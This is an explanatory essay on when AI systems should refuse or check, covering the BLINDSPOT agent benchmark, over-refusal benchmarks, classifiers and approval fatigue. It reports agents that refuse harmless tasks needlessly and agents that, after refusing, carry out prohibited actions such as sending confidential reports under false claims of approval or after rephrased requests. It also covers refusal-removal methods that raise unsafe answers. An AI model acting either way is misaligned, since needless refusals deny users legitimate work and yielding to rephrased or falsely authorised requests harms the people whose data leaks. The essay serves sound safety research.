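By the end of 2026, probes and cascades that use little compute had made continuous checking practical, but Anthropic didn't consider its safeguards good enough for its next models. On November 30, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that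 its safety and security measures can keep up with development.

Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

A filter that suited Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not suit a stronger model, partly because a more capable model can give more dangerous help, so each miss does more damage. If a miss becomes 40 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, the best cut-off for refusal falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, and the same classifier has to refuse more harmless people. Pausing general release also keeps the new models from members of the public who would have used them harmlessly.

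## Timing refusals in long conversations and agent tasks

When a request unfolds over many messages, the first one may reveal little about where the conversation will end. Timing matters even more for an agent, which is a model that can use tools such as a file system or an email account. A monitor can still limit the damage from a harmful answer by stopping it partway through, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

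*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves both problems. A finance analyst asks an agent to find and summarise a confidential report. Later the analyst tells the agent to send it to an outside consultant and falsely claims that management has approved this. In a harmless version, the analyst asks the agent to send the report to a colleague who is allowed to read it. Both conversations open with the same request, so a gate that decides from the first message must treat them alike.

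### Refusals that don't last

BLINDSPOT tests agents on 35 scenarios of this kind, in areas such as finance, customer service and software operations, with 22 types of attack. The agent works in a simulated workplace that tracks files, permissions and approvals. A simulated user talks to it for an average of 14.7 turns and can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or claiming to have permission.

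The benchmark sorts each conversation into one of five outcomes: a permitted task completed, a permitted task refused, a prohibited task carried out, a prohibited task refused, or a run left unresolved by a technical failure. Automatic checks examine what the agent did, and judge models and human reviewers handle unclear cases. Judging by the agent's final reply alone would have missed 22% of the prohibited actions and 18% of the needless refusals.

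Asif and colleagues also measure how often a correct refusal later gives way:

$$\text{post-refusal failure rate} = \frac{\text{conversations with a refusal, then the prohibited action}}{\text{conversations with an initial refusal}}$$

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. The first three columns of figures cover conversations with an attack. The last covers harmless versions of the attack scenarios, which keep the same task and tools but remove whatever made the request prohibited.

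| Model | Refused at first | Failed after refusing | Prohibited action overall | Harmless versions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 41% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 58% | 32% |

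A user who is refused can ask again, so misses add up over repeated requests, just as false alarms add up over repeated checks. GPT-4o carried out the prohibited action in 5% of conversations limited to one turn, 11% of those limited to four and 22% of full-length ones. Seeing the agent's replies also helped attackers, as GPT-4o's failure rate was 11% instead of 22% when the simulated user couldn't see them.

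Refusals should not all be permanent, because approval might arrive later. In the example of the confidential report, the agent should check the approval record each time someone asks it to send the file. That way, new facts can change its decision but a reworded request can't.

Across all harmless tasks in BLINDSPOT, over-refusal ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. Models that carried out more prohibited actions also tended to refuse more harmless tasks, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 across the 13 models. In OR-Bench, the two errors moved in opposite directions. The BLINDSPOT models seem to differ mainly in how well they tell permitted actions from prohibited ones, and less in how cautious they are. Some of that difference probably reflects general ability, since the models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6.

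Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some of their figures conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly refused and then failed in 4% of all attack conversations, but its total failure rate is only 2%. Llama-3.3-70B reportedly completed 97% of harmless tasks but refused 10% of them. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, but they leave the order of the top few uncertain.

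### Harmless requests deep in a conversation

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks, one for single prompts and one for long conversations. The single-prompt benchmark, XSB, extends XSTest to 12 types of prompt, with 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. It also marks the words most likely to cause a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL refused 27.4% according to the detailed results, although the text of the paper gives 57.2%. Questions about fictional people's private details, such as Harry Potter's social security number, caused many of the refusals.

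The conversation benchmark, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. One scenario is set in a civilisation where people use magic to control one another's thoughts. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would look unsafe on their own.

DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20, so it fully answered about 51% from the sixth turn onwards. Qwen2-VL fell from just under 40% to 27%. Yuan, Nie and colleagues suggest that the models' replies drift away from the scenario, and that each reply that drifts then becomes context for the next.

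The test's design could explain the decline more simply. The models received the scenario only at the first turn. After that they got the current prompt and up to four of their most recent replies, so by turn 20 a model might have had no description of the magical world. Refusing could then be a reasonable response to the text it still had. The decline might be much smaller in a chat service that keeps the whole conversation.

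Like OverBench, MS-XSB measures only over-refusal. That matters because someone who wants real instructions can also invent a magical world.

### Trying a refused request again

Most later checks can only add refusals. Yuan, Nie and colleagues tested three ways of removing refusals without retraining the model. They first used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to the model's output, to find the words behind a refusal. In one model, it identified the marked trigger words with 82% accuracy. The three methods then tell the model to ignore those words, have a language model rephrase the request, or directly reduce the model's attention to those words.

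The table averages the results for four Llama models on XSB.

| Fix | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 50.3% | 0.40 |
| Ignore the words | 93.0% | 52.6% | 0.40 |
| Rephrase the request | 97.7% | 53.3% | 0.44 |
| Reduce attention to the words | 95.7% | 61.0% | 0.35 |

Every fix made every model answer more unsafe prompts as well as more safe ones. Rephrasing gave the best trade-off, removing about three-quarters of the needless refusals while increasing the share of unsafe answers by three percentage points. Reducing attention was the most dangerous, raising the share of unsafe prompts that Llama-2-13B answered from 28.5% to 44.0%.

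These models answered half of the unsafe prompts even without a fix, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected systems. Yuan, Nie and colleagues also tested the fixes only on single prompts. Automatic rephrasing could be risky in a long conversation, because BLINDSPOT's simulated attackers also rephrase refused requests.

### What a late refusal is like for the user

A refusal late in a conversation can also hurt the user in a way that a refusal of the first message probably wouldn't. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals in mental health conversations with chatbots, and interviewed 16 of the 53.

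Some users relied on the chatbot as a companion and saw a refusal as a break in that relationship. One said it felt like "losing a friend", and another felt "kind of betrayed" despite knowing it was only a machine following safety rules. Gentle redirection didn't always help. One user preferred blunt refusals because they were at least easy to recognise. A clinician warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help them.

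One user later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, although others thought its refusals were wrong. The professionals generally supported referring people in crisis to human care. Participants rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effects at 4.07 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

The study doesn't compare early refusals with late ones, and only six of the people interviewed were users. Its survey scenarios came from news reports and online posts, which tend to describe bad experiences. The study is good evidence that a late refusal can cause distress, but it can't show how often that happens or whether an earlier refusal would have been better.

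Refusing earlier would also mean deciding with less evidence. Participants suggested explaining the chatbot's limits at the start and asking what the user means before refusing. Clinicians already work this way when they assess suicide risk. They ask about plans, means and past attempts, and become more concerned with each worrying answer. Asking a question can produce evidence about the user's purpose, which answering the request does not, and each reply is another observation in the terms of Wald's test. People can lie, so questions work better for clearing up a misunderstanding than for verifying a claim of authority.

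### How often an agent should check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of when an agent should ask its user to confirm that the work so far is correct. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ steps are all correct is $p^k$, which is 31% for $p = 0.93$ and 16 steps. A user who checks only at the end therefore often has to find an early mistake and wait for the agent to redo everything after it, while checking every step wastes time on work that was fine. In simulations, total time was lowest when the user checked more than once but not after every step.

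Zhou and colleagues built a scheduler that places checkpoints to minimize task time and tested it with 48 people supervising a simulated agent. Compared with a single check at the end, it reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced time by about 29% when the mistake came early but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, so the savings would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent.

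The scheduler minimises only time, so it could skip the check before an agent permanently deletes a file if the agent is usually right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

### One harmless task on three schedules

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices and email a supplier a corrected statement. The task takes 40 actions. The agent can undo 38 of them, such as moving files, but not the permanent deletion or the email.

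Assume that a check on the opening request wrongly refuses 5% of such tasks because deleting financial records sounds suspicious. For checks on individual actions, BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives error rates for the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 actions that overstepped the agent's task. Assume also that the agent tries to delete the wrong invoice in 2% of tasks and moves files to the wrong folder in another 2%. If all errors are independent, 1,000 tasks turn out roughly as follows.

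| When the system checks | Tasks with a false alarm | Wrong deletions that go through | Wrong moves that go through | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Before each action | 148 | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Before irreversible actions | 8 | 3 | 20 | 2 |

The check at the start can refuse a harmless task, and it can't catch mistakes the agent makes later. Checking every action catches most mistakes but interrupts about one task in seven. Checking only the two irreversible actions prevents as many wrong deletions as checking every action, with far fewer false alarms, and the manager can put misplaced files back.

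The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. Refusing at the thirtieth action may leave files half sorted and the supplier without a statement, whereas refusing at the start wastes no work. An agent that asks the manager a question and then continues avoids both problems.

If a person does the checking, the second schedule interrupts them 40 times, and people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an Anthropic test described by the software blog Hyrax, people caught 13.6% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The share people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6%, a manager who reviewed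 every action would miss about 17 of the 20 wrong deletions.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may pay more attention to one substantial question than to dozens of small ones, though they may also reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted.

Few agent actions seem to need the strictest check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements without seeing the customers' full systems. About half the calls were for software engineering, so the share may be higher in other work.

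Labelling an action reversible can also be misleading. An agent can withdraw access to a confidential file, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if someone has already read it. Several harmless-looking actions can combine into a harmful one, and attacks of this kind were the most successful against all 13 models in BLINDSPOT. A check before an irreversible action therefore needs to consider the steps that led up to it.

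### Letting the agent choose when to check

An agent can also learn when to check whether a step is safe. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, in which an agent plans each step, may write a safety check, and then either acts or refuses. Giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 instructions to work this way and a refusal tool, without any training, raised their refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to 92% and 91%, respectively, but also raised their refusals of harmless tasks from 0% to 19% and 24%.

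Training affected the models differently. Phi-4, a cautious model, went from refusing 43% of harmless tasks to 19%, while its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%. It wrote a safety check on about 30% of turns, and these checks took up far more text in harmful tasks than in harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one on 72% of turns. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without the safety check, it refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 15%. The check made the model more cautious overall, but it raised refusals by 28 percentage points on harmful tasks and only 8 on harmless ones.
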